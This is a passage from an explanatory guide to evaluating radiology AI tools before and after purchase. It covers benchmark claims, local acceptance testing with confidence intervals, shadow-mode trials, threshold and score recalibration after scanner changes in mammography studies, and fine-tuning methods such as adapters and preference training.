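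3. Find out who chose the cases, who decided the correct answers and who paid.
4. Look for a metric that fits the intended use, with a confidence interval, and for separate results on normal and abnormal cases.
5. If the tool receives text as well as images, look for a test without the images.
6. Drop the tools that are clearly worse, and treat those with overlapping intervals as tied until a local test separates them.

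A claim by Mosaic Clinical Technologies is a good practice example. The company reports that its report-drafting models raised detection by about 41% on average across 35 conditions on CT, and by as much as 110% for one of them. Its researchers ran the models on scans that radiologists had already read without AI. Panels of radiologists then reviewed a random sample of the cases that the AI draft, the original report or both had flagged, without knowing which had flagged each case.

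The blinding is a strength, but nobody reviewed the cases in which both the AI and the original radiologists found nothing, so the study doesn't count findings that both missed. The percentage also appears to be relative to what the original radiologists found, since it can exceed 100%. If they had found 100 fractures and the AI found another 73, detection would rise by 73% even if the AI had missed half of the original 100. A buyer should ask how many of the original findings the AI missed and how many false findings it made per 100 scans. The company ran the study on products still under investigation, so the result also fails the first step for anyone who wants to buy a tool this year.

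Some questions will remain open however good the benchmark is, and these belong in the local test:

| Question | What a benchmark can contribute |
|---|---|
| Which product finds more disease on the same scans? | An answer, if it tested the current versions |
| Does a chatbot or report generator use the image? | An answer, if it includes a test without images |
| How many of the flags here will be false? | A rough estimate, after adjusting for local prevalence |
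| Does the tool cope with this hospital's scanners and patients? | At best a hint, from results at similar sites |
| Does the software raise an error when an image fails to arrive? | Nothing |
| Will these radiologists notice when the tool is wrong? | Nothing |

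## Testing a tool on the hospital's own patients

Local acceptance testing shows how a tool performs on a particular hospital's scanners and patients, which a benchmark can indicate only roughly at best. The preview text of the American College of Radiology's practice parameter recommends that clinicians qualified to use the tool evaluate it. They can test it in an environment disconnected from patient care, or release it to a few colleagues first. The text gives no minimum number of cases or pass mark, so each department has to work out both.

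### A plan before the results

The same text has practices agree on what counts as acceptable performance before the evaluation starts. A plan for the clot-detection tool might look like this (the entries are invented):

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use | Moves CT scans of adults with a suspected lung clot up the queue; a radiologist still reads every scan |
| Version | The exact version and threshold the hospital would run |
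| Cases | Consecutive scans from both scanners until 200 show a clot |
| Reference standard | Two chest radiologists who do not see the AI reading, and a third if they disagree |
| Accuracy | Lower end of the 95% interval for sensitivity at least 80%; no more than one false flag per correct flag |
| Delivery | A reading for at least 95% of eligible scans, and before the radiologist starts dictating in at least 85% |
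| Breakdown | By scanner, emergency or outpatient, age group and sex |

The first row determines most of the others. If the hospital later wants to use the tool to look for unsuspected clots on routine chest scans, it needs to run a new test, partly because those scans use different dye timing. The College also says a practice considering an adult tool for children should first evaluate it on children's scans.

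A hospital testing a tool benefits from knowing how often its own radiologists are wrong. *Retrospective analysis and prospective validation of an AI-based software* (Zia, Fletcher and colleagues, 2022) describes how a Melbourne trauma centre tested a tool for intracranial haemorrhage (bleeding inside the skull). Radiologists first reviewed head CT scans from before the tool was installed, to find out how many bleeds the department was missing. After installation, a neuroradiologist checked a month of scans. The first step shows the most the tool could add. If radiologists already find 198 of every 200 bleeds, the tool can catch at most two more.

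### How many cases

Suppose the tool finds 45 of the 50 clots in a test. Its measured sensitivity is 90%, but another 50 patients would probably give a different figure. A 95% confidence interval shows how far off the measurement could reasonably be. Wilson's method works well even with few cases:

Interval = [s + z²/2n ± z × √(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here s is the measured sensitivity, n is the number of patients with the disease and z is 1.96.

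| Clots found | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 60% to 98% |
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 79% to 96% |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85% to 93% |

Under the plan above, only the last result passes. The result with 50 clots narrowly misses, and the sensible response is to add cases, since the tool may well be good enough. A cruder rule, such as accepting any tool that finds at least 45 of 50 clots, would often accept inadequate tools and reject adequate ones. A tool that really finds 85% of clots would pass 22% of the time, and one that really finds 90% would fail 38% of the time.

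Sensitivity is measured only on patients who have the condition, so a test with many patients can still give an imprecise estimate of how often a tool misses it. *Development and External Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* tested a tool for subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed on the surface of the brain, on 519 consecutive emergency scans from five smaller hospitals. Only eight showed such a bleed. The tool found all eight, so its sensitivity was 100%, with a confidence interval from 68% to 100%. The estimate of specificity was more precise because it was based on the 511 other patients. Specificity was 87%, or about 66 false alarms, with an interval from about 84% to 90%.

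Collecting enough diseased cases takes longer when the disease is rarer. *Long-term Real-world Performance of a Pulmonary Embolism Detection and Re-prioritization Algorithm* (Xi, Long and colleagues, 2025), a study of two US hospitals, counted 3,565 reports of clots in 30,348 scans for suspected clots, or about 12%. At that rate, collecting 200 clots takes about 1,700 scans, or about four months at one of the hospitals, which did roughly 440 such scans a month. In breast screening, where perhaps 0.6% of women have cancer, collecting 50 cancers takes about 8,300 consecutive mammograms, and collecting 200 takes more than 33,000.

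That is why testers use sets enriched with known cases from the archive. A set of 200 mammograms with cancer and 200 without gives a good estimate of sensitivity after only 400 readings. But the positive predictive value (PPV) measured on this set does not apply to the screening programme. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the tool would flag 180 women with cancer and 10 without, for a PPV of 95%. In the programme, its PPV would be about 10%. Any PPV from *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* has the same limitation, because 62.7% of the 375 emergency patients had a bleed.

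How testers pick the added cases can also distort the measured sensitivity. A search of old reports for the word "cancer" returns the cancers that radiologists recognised, which tend to be the easier ones. The set should also include cancers that screening missed and doctors found later. Testers should draw the healthy cases at random from ordinary work, so that they include the scars, implants and blurred images that cause false alarms.

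### A reference standard the tool has not touched

The people who decide which patients have the disease should not see the AI reading first. If they do, they may agree with it too often, which would make the tool look more accurate than it is.

Xi and colleagues had a form of this problem. They used the radiologists' reports as the reference standard, but in 87% of cases the AI reading arrived before the radiologist began dictating. If the AI failed to flag a clot and this led the radiologist to overlook it, the study did not count the AI's miss. The software that extracted the diagnoses from the reports also came from a vendor. The study covers three years of ordinary use, and having experts reread 30,000 scans was hardly practical, but its sensitivity figures may be too high.

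In a smaller test, two radiologists can read every scan, which gives a better standard for judging the AI. At five minutes a scan each, they would spend about 33 hours in total on 200 scans. A quicker method is to compare the AI reading with the original report and have experts review only the scans where the two disagree. When researchers did this with a lung-clot tool, the original radiologists were right in 88.7% of the disagreements and the AI in 11.3%, according to Respiratory Therapy.

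This still leaves the clots that both the tool and the radiologist missed. In *Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage*, Savage, Tanwar and colleagues (2024) had a panel review every disagreement and a subset of the other scans. A hospital can do the same by adding to its review, say, 100 randomly chosen scans in which neither the tool nor the radiologist found disease.

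### Running it in shadow mode

Archived cases test the software but not its connection to the hospital's systems. To test that connection, the department runs the tool in shadow mode, where it reads live examinations but the clinicians treating the patients don't see its readings.

The first thing to count is scans that should have had a reading but got none. Suppose 50 patients have clots, and the tool rejects four of their scans as unreadable and finds clots in 43 of the other 46. The manufacturer might leave out the rejected scans and report a sensitivity of 93%, but the tool flagged only 86% of the hospital's patients with clots. Late readings matter too. In the study by Xi and colleagues, 5% of readings had not arrived when the radiologist finished dictating.

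Shadow mode also shows whether the right images reach the tool. A scanner can produce several versions of one scan, with thin or thick slices. At the hospital in *External validation of a top-ranked model*, every scan for clots was available in both 1 mm and 3 mm slices, and the researchers tested the model only on the 1 mm version. If a hospital tests a tool on thin slices but its routing software then sends the tool thick ones, the test results no longer apply.

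While the readings are hidden, the tool will sooner or later flag a clot that the radiologist has missed, and a patient will be at home without treatment. Someone outside the patient's care should therefore check each flag that disagrees with the report, within a day if possible, and have the report corrected when the tool is right. The hospital also has to protect the scans it sends out. The College's text recommends removing identifying details wherever feasible and, if they stay in, having a contract with the manufacturer on data handling.

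### Scanners, protocols and patients

Small technical choices can change a tool's results considerably. *Performance of a deep-learning-based lung nodule detection system* ran one nodule detector on the same patients' scans at three slice thicknesses. The scans contained 188 nodules.

| Slice thickness | Nodules found | Sensitivity | False marks per scan | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 150 | 79.8% | 2.8 | 46.4% |
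| 1 mm | 172 | 91.5% | 5.2 | 34.8% |
| 0.25 mm | 163 | 86.7% | 4.7 | 36.1% |

A department that switched from 5 mm to 1 mm slices would find 22 more nodules among these patients, but it would also get nearly twice as many false marks. Its radiologists might well think someone had changed the software. The finest slices did not give the best sensitivity, so a department can't assume better images mean better AI readings.

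A tool's accuracy also depends on the patients. Xi and colleagues compared a safety-net hospital, which treats many people without insurance, with a university hospital. The clot tool's sensitivity was lower for outpatients at the safety-net hospital, for younger patients, for men with a low body mass index and for non-Hispanic Black patients. Its overall sensitivity was below the 80% reported in earlier work. The statistical model adjusted for several patient characteristics but not for clot size. Some of these groups may have had smaller clots, which would explain the misses but not make them less serious for the patients.

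*Real-World Performance Evaluation of a Commercial Deep Learning Model* (Chavoshi, Mansuri and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in a much larger evaluation of a haemorrhage tool, which examined performance by type of bleed and group of patients. The study covered 101,944 head CT scans from 17 hospitals, according to Willemink's *Real‑world validation still matters for imaging AI*. Specificity was 97.6%, but sensitivity among outpatients was only 72.2%, and the tool also did worse on older bleeds and those under 10 mm. Outpatients are more likely to have small or old bleeds, so these results probably reflect much the same weakness. An outpatient clinic that relied on the tool's average sensitivity would overestimate how many of its patients' bleeds the tool would detect.

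Some tools vary less. One clot detector performed consistently across dozens of scanner models in a study of more than 1,200 scans, according to Health Imaging's *Commercially available AI tool detects 76% of PE that rads initially missed*. In Xi and colleagues' analysis, the scanner dropped out of the final model for sensitivity, although they had excluded scans from the newest type of machine. For clot detection, the mix of patients may therefore matter more than the scanner. Still, AMJ's *AI Accuracy in Pulmonary Embolism Diagnosis*, which summarises a 2025 meta-analysis, reports that performance consistently fell when researchers tested such tools on outside data.

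The College's text therefore asks for local cases from different scanner makers, models and protocols, with a range of image quality that includes low-dose scans where the hospital uses them. In *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, Antulov, Kusk and colleagues (2026) tested a tool on three months of consecutive emergency scans at a Danish hospital and compared it with a first-year trainee, a useful comparison wherever trainees read scans at night. The test was careful but fell short of the College's request because all the scans came from one scanner. A hospital with two scanners would have to repeat the test on the second.

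Splitting results into small subgroups can also produce alarming or reassuring numbers by chance. *Validation of a Deep Learning Tool in the Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage* reports a specificity of 83.3% for just 11 scans made at a high tube voltage. That figure probably reflects one false alarm among six patients without a hemorrhage, and the 95% confidence interval for five out of six runs from 44% to 97%. The 100% sensitivity in a group of five scans is no more informative.

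A hospital needs about 200 diseased cases from each of two scanners to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between a sensitivity of 90% on one and 80% on the other. Few hospitals will have enough cases for more than one or two such comparisons, so it makes sense to name those in the plan. If the tool does badly in any other small group, it makes sense to collect more cases from that group before dropping the tool or dismissing the result.

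### Whether anyone gets a report sooner

An accurate triage tool can still be useless if it doesn't speed up reports. The best example is the study by Savage and colleagues, which followed 9,954 head CT scans at one US centre, the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where a pop-up window alerted radiologists to suspected bleeds. The product came from Aidoc, according to Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times*.

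In the first phase, in May and June 2021, radiologists read 3,716 scans without the AI. In the second, from the end of September to early December, they read 6,238 with it. The average time to report a scan with a bleed was 147.1 minutes without AI and 149.9 minutes with it, a difference that could be chance. Sensitivity barely moved, from 98.6% to 98.9%, and specificity fell from 99.8% to 99.3%, which was statistically significant. (The abstract also gives a PPV of 99.7% with AI, but the other figures imply about 97.5%.)

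The radiologists were already finding nearly every bleed, so the tool had little room to improve their accuracy. The lack of a measured time saving is more surprising. The two phases fell in different months and scans were not randomly assigned to them, so a busier autumn could have hidden a small saving, though probably not a large one.

Earlier studies were more favourable. O'Neill, Xi and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reprioritization of the Reading Worklist Using Artificial Intelligence*, found that reports on bleeds came sooner when the software reordered the worklist. Part of the difference may be that a pop-up relies on a busy radiologist to stop and open the flagged scan.

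The length of the queue probably matters too. *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* measured how long scans waited before a radiologist opened them, at a hospital that also used an Aidoc pop-up. The median outpatient wait was 35 minutes for flagged scans and 326 minutes for unflagged ones, though only 39 outpatient scans were flagged. In the emergency department, the medians were 14 minutes for flagged scans and 16 for unflagged ones. A tool can't save much time on a scan that a radiologist would open within a quarter of an hour anyway. The study compared flagged with unflagged scans and didn't include a period without AI, so some of the outpatient difference may come from doctors phoning about patients who were visibly ill.

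A hospital should first check how long urgent scans wait now, because it may not need the tool if the wait is only 15 minutes. During a limited release, it can then test whether the alerts speed up reporting by switching them on and off in randomly chosen weeks and comparing the reporting times for patients with bleeds. Choosing the weeks at random helps keep seasonal differences from distorting the comparison.

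### Recording the result as a local profile

The governance group then accepts the tool, rejects it or accepts it with limits, such as use only for emergency patients. Changing a tool that has failed is a separate process with its own rules. The College's text recommends keeping the test protocol and results together with the tool's version, its intended use and the rules for which scans it receives. It also recommends keeping minutes of the group's decisions, including any risks the group chose to accept. If a scanner begins to cause problems two years later, staff will need these records to tell whether the test covered it.

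*From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* proposes a standard form for this record, modelled on the antibiogram, a hospital's table of which antibiotics still work against the bacteria its laboratory finds. Because resistance differs between hospitals, doctors consult their own hospital's table when they must choose a drug before the patient's results are back. The AI version would list each tool's sensitivity, specificity, positive predictive value, false alarms and typical misses, broken down by scanner, protocol, care setting and patient group. It would also state the threshold, the reference standard and the effect on reporting times. The department would update it after the scanner, software, protocol or patient population changed.

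The form assumes that a tool's accuracy depends on the hospital where it is used, and the article cites a study by Sorin and colleagues (2025) of the factors that affect AI detection of lung clots. The slice-thickness figures above fit that view. The comparison with antibiograms is weaker, as the article concedes, because laboratories test bacteria by standard methods while each hospital decides for itself who had a clot. Two hospitals' profiles will be hard to compare unless they used the same kind of reference standard. The article is an opinion piece and offers no evidence that hospitals with such a profile harm fewer patients than those without one.

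### What testing costs, and a version for small hospitals

In *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice*, Nilsen, Svedberg and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 of the 40 staff in a Swedish radiology department (radiologists, technologists and a physician assistant). One radiologist recalled a validation study before the launch, on "a hundred or up to a thousand cases", to see how the tool performed with local patients, machines and settings. The range is so wide that the radiologist may not have known the details, and the paper does not report the results.

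A technologist said it often takes a year to set everything up the way the staff want it. The department also had to decide who would follow up a finding, and it changed its routine so that some patients stayed until they had their results. Another radiologist described reading scans alongside the tool and gaining trust in it when the two agreed. Such agreement is a poor substitute for a test, because most scans are normal and easy to agree on. Nilsen and colleagues acknowledge that the people who volunteered for the interviews may have been keener on AI than their coworkers.

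This hospital had about 4,000 employees. A small practice can fairly object that it can't spare months for testing, and *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* answers with a minimum version:

1. Define what the tool is for.
2. Put together a representative set of local cases.
3. Compare the AI readings with the radiologists' interpretations or a better reference standard.
4. Check the results on the main scanners, protocols and care settings.

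After launch, the practice counts alerts, overrides and disagreements. The College suggests a team of a radiologist, someone from IT, a medical physicist, a quality and safety lead and a contact at the manufacturer. It allows one person to fill several of these roles, and a larger health system, a regional group or the manufacturer to supply some of the help. The practice should still choose the test cases itself, since a manufacturer has an interest in which ones are included.

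The article doesn't estimate the cost of this testing. A technologist in the Swedish study spoke of "millions", presumably of kronor, for licences and hardware, and the staff time for a small test would cost little by comparison. One radiologist could read 100 archived scans in about eight hours. If the tool processed all 100 without a technical failure, its true failure rate is probably below 3%. But if the scans were consecutive and 10 of them showed clots, finding nine would leave the sensitivity anywhere from 60% to 98%. A small practice would learn more in the same eight hours by testing 50 scans with known clots from its archive and 50 other scans chosen at random.

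Small hospitals can also pool their cases. At the same rate, the five hospitals that had eight subarachnoid bleeds in a month would have nearly 100 in a year, enough for a usable estimate of sensitivity. Each hospital would still have to test some of its own scans to check that they reach the tool and that the readings come back for the right patient.

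## Adjusting and fine-tuning a tool with local clinicians

If a tool fails its local test, the department may be able to change it instead of giving it up. The options below are listed from the smallest change to the largest.

| Change | What it alters | What it can repair |
|---|---|---|
| New threshold | One number, the score at which the tool flags an examination | Too many or too few flags |
| Recalibrated scores | A formula that converts old scores into new ones | Scores that mean different things on different scanners |
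| Adapter | A small set of numbers added to the model | Findings the tool recognises poorly |
| Full retraining | All the model's internal parameters | The same, including images unlike any it was trained on |

A department can sensibly start at the top of the table, because the smaller changes need fewer labelled cases and are easier to undo. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) helps show how far down the table it has to go. Changing the threshold or recalibrating one scanner's scores doesn't change the order in which the tool ranks that scanner's examinations, so only training can raise a low AUROC. If AUROC on that scanner is high but the tool flags half the patients, a new threshold may be enough. The department should calculate AUROC separately for each scanner, since pooling scores that run on different scales can make a good tool look poor.

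### A threshold that recalled nearly half the women

The breast screening service in Grampian, Scotland, has tested a commercial tool called Mia twice. The first test used 55,916 mammograms from 2016 to 2019 that radiologists had already read. The second test, described in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026), used the tool in live screening.

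At the threshold set by its manufacturer, Kheiron, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women for more tests, compared with the 5.0% that the service itself had recalled. Mia ranked the mammograms well, with an AUROC of 0.95, but the threshold was far too low for this service. Kheiron had calibrated the tool on an older model of the mammography machine that Grampian used.

The researchers gave Kheiron part of the data to work out a new threshold. When they applied the threshold month by month, the recall rate jumped on four of the five machines, each at a different date. They found from the image files that each jump coincided with an upgrade of the mammography machine's own software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Mia itself hadn't changed, but its monthly recall rate went from 8.3–13.2% with the old machine software to 23.8–38.6% with the new. The radiologists who did the first reading performed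 about as well after the upgrade as before.

Kheiron therefore set two thresholds, 0.27 for the old machine software and 0.43 for the new. The researchers tested both thresholds on 45,444 mammograms that Kheiron had not used to set them.

| | Original threshold | Two new thresholds | First radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 48.3% | 13.0% | 5.4% |
| Cancers flagged, of 303 | 298 | 277 | 261 |
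| Specificity | 52.1% | 87.6% | 95.2% |

With the new thresholds, Mia missed 21 more cancers but avoided 16,012 false alarms, or about 760 for each additional cancer missed. Almost any programme that weighed the two by net benefit would accept that trade-off. But Mia still flagged 13.0% of women, above the 9% recall rate that UK screening standards allow, so a radiologist would have to check its flags before the programme recalled anyone.

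Resetting the threshold took a lot of data. Kheiron received mammograms from 200 women with confirmed cancer, and then mammograms of 35 more cancers because too few of the first set were taken after the upgrade. Screening in Grampian finds about 150 cancers a year, so collecting 200 takes about 16 months, and another upgrade could make the new threshold obsolete before then.

The second test, in 2023, covered 10,889 women. Kheiron advised recalibrating the tool first, but de Vries and colleagues report that time and governance constraints prevented this. They used thresholds from the earlier data and paused all changes to the mammography machines during the study. The tool flagged 14.6% of the women, compared with 13.0% in the first test. The researchers suggest that chance or a change in the machines' software may have caused the difference. The service was also using a newer version of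 Mia.

The imperfect threshold did little harm because radiologists reviewed each mammogram that Mia flagged but they had not flagged themselves. They reviewed 1,345 such mammograms, recalled 55 women and found 11 more cancers. A tool that recalled women directly would not have had this protection. A hospital will also have to upgrade its machines at some point while it uses the tool.

### The same problem in London and Switzerland

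Google's mammography tool needed a similar correction. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran it silently at two London screening services between November 2023 and February 2024, without affecting the women's care. The lead author and several others work at Google. The researchers had set the starting thresholds using mammograms from about 2016.

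After two weeks, the tool's recall rates at the two services were 11.3% and 12.3%, while the first radiologists' were 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers wanted the tool's rate to be no more than two percentage points above the first radiologist's, so they raised the thresholds without changing the model's parameters. In the following weeks, the first service met the target, with recall rates of 6.7% for the tool and 4.7% for the radiologists. The second service missed it, with rates of 10% and 4.7%.

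Kelly and colleagues adjusted the threshold by recall rate because they didn't yet know which women had cancer. This method gives an answer within weeks, but it only controls the number of flags and can't show how many cancers the higher threshold misses. The whole study had only 73 cancers to check this against. A rise in recalls may also be correct if more of the women have cancer. However, the researchers report that AUROC, calculated for each breast, was 0.98 in both the old data and live use, which suggests that the threshold was the main problem.

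In their older data, the tool recalled 10.9% of women imaged on the Hologic Selenia Dimensions and 6.3% of those imaged on an earlier Hologic model. Grampian also uses the Selenia Dimensions, so two unrelated AI products had trouble with the same machine. Kelly and colleagues expect that new thresholds can compensate for moderate changes of this kind, but large changes in the images may require retraining.

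A Swiss study shows where a new threshold stops being enough. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran a commercial tool on 22,673 mammograms from three kinds of machine. The tool gives each mammogram a score from 0 to 100. They compared a single threshold of 23 with a separate one for each machine:

| Machine | Flagged at 23 | Sensitivity at 23 | Own threshold | Flagged | Sensitivity |
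|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 90.5% | 37 | 12.9% | 87.8% |
| GE | 22.7% | 90.5% | 30 | 17.2% | 90.5% |
| Philips | 5.0% | 65.7% | 16 | 8.4% | 77.1% |

Separate thresholds cut the share of women flagged from 18.6% to 12.7% and slightly raised overall sensitivity. But the tool still missed 8 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on the Philips machine. An executive at iCAD, which makes the tool, told the researchers that most of the tool's training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, which may explain the poor result. Blum and colleagues say that a programme may have to stop using a tool on a particular machine, and that seems right for the Philips machine.

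The separate thresholds may also perform less well in practice than in the study, because the researchers chose and tested them on the same mammograms. There were too few cancers to set some aside for testing, and the Philips figures are based on only 35 cancers.

### Choosing the new threshold

To reset a threshold, a department needs to know how many more patients with the disease it would find and how many more flags it would get. It can measure these on different sets of cases, as Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues did in Munich (*Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis*, 2025). They measured sensitivity on 563 chest X-rays labelled by radiologists, many from patients with disease. They then counted flags at each threshold, which needed no labels, on 15,786 ordinary X-rays from one year at the hospital.

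They lowered the threshold until one more percentage point of sensitivity would require flagging more than an additional 1% of patients. If 10% of patients have the disease, one point of sensitivity is 0.1% of all patients, so at that limit only one in ten of the new flags is correct, which is no better than picking patients at random. The rule therefore gives the lowest defensible threshold, and most departments should set theirs well above it.

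The manufacturer's threshold was too high for pleural effusions (fluid around the lung) in outpatients, and the tool detected only 46.8% of them. Using the lowest defensible threshold increased detection to 87.2%, but it also raised the share of outpatients flagged from 10.6% to 44.0%. For lung nodules in inpatients, the manufacturer's threshold was too low. Raising it improved specificity from 68.3% to 82.0% without causing the tool to miss any more nodules, though only 11 patients in that check had nodules.

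A clinic can also set the threshold by how many patients its staff can handle. In *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow*, a 2026 study, researchers used 114,229 local mammograms to find the score that separated the 10% of women with the highest risk scores from the rest, because they expected the clinic to be able to handle that many. They estimated that about 60 in every 1,000 of these women would have cancer. This keeps the workload manageable, but someone still has to check how many cancers fall just below the threshold.

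Some products can't be recalibrated for a local hospital. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* (2026) compared two commercial tools at the manufacturers' thresholds, without recalibrating them for the hospital, because scores and adjustable thresholds were not available for both.

### Recalibrating the scores

Separate thresholds give each machine a suitable number of flags, but the same score still means different things on different machines. In the Swiss data, the median score for cancers found by screening was 75 on the Siemens machine and 28 on the Philips. A radiologist who mostly reads Siemens mammograms may be reassured by a score of 28 on a Philips mammogram, where that score is typical of a cancer.

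Recalibration puts the scores on a common scale. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, do this by matching ranks:

New score = the score with the same rank on the original scanner

If 95% of mammograms from the new scanner score below 0.40, and 95% of those from the original scanner score below 0.60, the adjustment converts a new-scanner score of 0.40 to 0.60. The department can then keep its old threshold, and the adjustment doesn't require knowing which women have cancer. About 250 mammography examinations from the new scanner were enough, and a service the size of Grampian's performs that many in less than a week.

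On the scanner where the model had performed worst, the correction raised the Youden index from 0.30 to 0.65. On two others, it hardly changed the index but roughly restored the intended balance between sensitivity and specificity. Several of the researchers worked for Kheiron, which makes Mia.

Matching ranks assumes that the new scanner is used on much the same patients as the old one. If a hospital installs it in a clinic for women at high risk, more patients should have high scores. The method would lower those scores and push cancers below the threshold. It is safest when the same population moves from one machine to another.

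If clinicians want to read a score as a probability, the department needs labelled cases as well. One simple method, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw output by a constant before turning it into a probability:

Probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−raw output ÷ T))

Temperature scaling adjusts a model's stated probabilities by dividing its raw output by a number, T, before converting it to a probability. A raw output of 3 gives 95% when T is 1 and 82% when T is 2. The tester picks the T that makes the stated probabilities best match what happened to local patients. *Cross-Sensor and Cross-Population Generalization of Deep Learning Models for Digital Mammography* (2026) compares five model designs on mammograms from four countries and calls local recalibration "not optional" once a model leaves the population it was trained on.

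The same comparison shows why recalibration may fall short. When the models moved to new settings, AUROC fell by 0.2 to 0.3, and sensitivity at 95% specificity fell by 20 to 36 percentage points. Testers normally measure this sensitivity by choosing a new threshold for each set of patients, so the drop remains even after the threshold is adjusted. Temperature scaling can't help either, because it doesn't change how the model ranks cases. A hospital that finds a loss like this has to retrain the model or use a different one.

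### How to fine-tune a model

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on new examples. The manufacturer usually has to run the training, because hospitals rarely get access to a commercial model's parameters. Local clinicians decide what needs fixing, supply the right answers and judge the result. Suppose a clot-detection tool often misses small clots on a hospital's new CT scanner:

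1. **Choose the failure.** The radiologists write down what should improve and by how much, for example that sensitivity for small clots on the new scanner should rise from 60% to at least 75% with no loss of specificity. "Make it better on our patients" is too vague to test.
2. **Label local cases.** Radiologists mark the clots on the images without seeing the AI reading. The set needs scans without clots and scans the tool already reads correctly. A model trained only on small clots may start to see them everywhere.
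3. **Settle disagreements.** As in local testing, two radiologists label each scan and a third decides when they differ. The team keeps the disputed scans, because dropping them would leave an easier test than the real work. It also records how often the two disagreed, since a model can't learn a distinction that its teachers don't make consistently.
4. **Split the data.** All scans from one patient go into the same part. Otherwise the model could recognise a patient's pacemaker or scarred lung in the test and repeat the answer it learned in training. The most recent months go into the test part, because the hospital will use the model on future patients.
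5. **Train.** The engineers show the model the training cases, usually mixed with some of its original ones so that it keeps its older skills. They use a separate set to decide when to stop.
6. **Test once on locked cases.** Nobody may use these cases during training. One set is local and the other comes from the tool's original test, and both the old and the new version read every scan.

If the team adjusts the model after testing it and then retests it on the same cases, the team is in effect training on those cases and needs a fresh set for testing.

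To compare models fairly, a hospital should fine-tune each candidate and then test them all on the same local cases. In the four-country mammography comparison, fine-tuning the models under controlled conditions, with the same data split for each, could reverse a published advantage for a foundation model (a large general model that others adapt to particular tasks).

### Adapters

A model's parameters sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. A matrix with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns holds 1,048,576 numbers, and full retraining can change every one. A low-rank adapter leaves the matrix as it is and adds a correction made from two much thinner ones:

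New matrix = original matrix + (B × A)

At rank 8, B has 1,024 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 1,024 columns. Each holds 8,192 numbers, so training adjusts 16,384 in total, or 1.6% of the original count. The software multiplies B by A to get a full-size matrix, then adds it to the original. Engineers usually start with B full of zeros so that the model behaves exactly like the original before training.

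The low rank limits how the correction can change the model, which makes it harder for the model to memorise a few hundred local scans. It also reduces the computer memory needed for training. If the result is bad, the hospital can remove the adapter to restore the original model.

An adapter may be too small to teach the model to read a kind of image it wasn't trained on. While switched on, it can also change the reading of any scan, including those with large clots that the tool used to detect, so even a small adapter needs the same tests as full retraining.

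### Learning from corrections and preferences

Radiologists produce training data when they edit AI drafts. In the simplest method, engineers pair the images with the report the radiologist signed and train the model to predict that report word by word. If the radiologist changed "small pneumothorax" in the draft to "no pneumothorax", the model becomes more likely to write "no pneumothorax" for similar images.

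An edit doesn't show why the radiologist made it. Some edits fix dangerous errors, while others replace "cardiac" with "heart". Word-by-word training gives the two much the same weight, so the model may learn a radiologist's style faster than it learns to stop missing collapsed lungs. Training also treats any error that a hurried radiologist leaves in the report as correct. Radiologists can help by ticking a box when an edit changes the medical meaning, so that engineers can give those cases more weight.

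Preferences work differently. A radiologist sees two drafts for the same scan and picks the better one. A common method, direct preference optimisation, then trains the model to reduce this quantity:

Loss = −log[1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (gain of chosen draft − gain of rejected draft)))]

A draft's gain is the logarithm of how many times more likely the new model is to write it than the original model was. The loss falls as the chosen draft becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. A higher value of the constant β keeps the new model closer to the original.

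When radiologists train a model by choosing between two draft reports, what it learns depends on how the drafts differ. If they differ in length, tone and accuracy, a radiologist may pick the shorter one, and the model learns to be brief. The model has to learn something about the image when the drafts differ only in which lung has the nodule. Asking radiologists to give a reason for each choice, or having a second radiologist repeat some of the comparisons, shows whether the preferences reflect medical judgment or personal taste.

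### Results so far

The best published test of an AI report writer tuned to particular radiologists concerns the impression, the short summary at the end of a report. *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions* (Phadke, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) compared two models on 200 CT reports by four radiologists at the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida. The company Rad AI had fine-tuned its model on two to five years of each radiologist's own reports, excluding the 200 in the test. The other model, GPT-4.1, was a general one given detailed instructions but no examples. Both models worked from the written findings, not the scans.

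Ten clinicians rated the impressions without knowing who or what had written them.

| | Radiologist | Tuned model | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 41 words | 34 words | 75 words |
| Correctness, out of 3 | 2.85 | 2.88 | 2.87 |
| Completeness, out of 3 | 2.87 | 2.74 | 2.95 |
| Conciseness, out of 3 | 2.75 | 2.84 | 1.30 |

These ratings come from the four radiologists who wrote the original reports. They much preferred their own impressions and the tuned model's to GPT-4.1's. Three other radiologists had the same preference, while three oncologists, who act on such reports, had no significant preference.

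The tuned model did not beat GPT-4.1 on correctness, so its main advantage seems to be that it writes like the radiologists. That is useful if it saves editing time, which the study didn't measure. GPT-4.1 is also an old model, and asking it for 40 words might have removed much of the difference.

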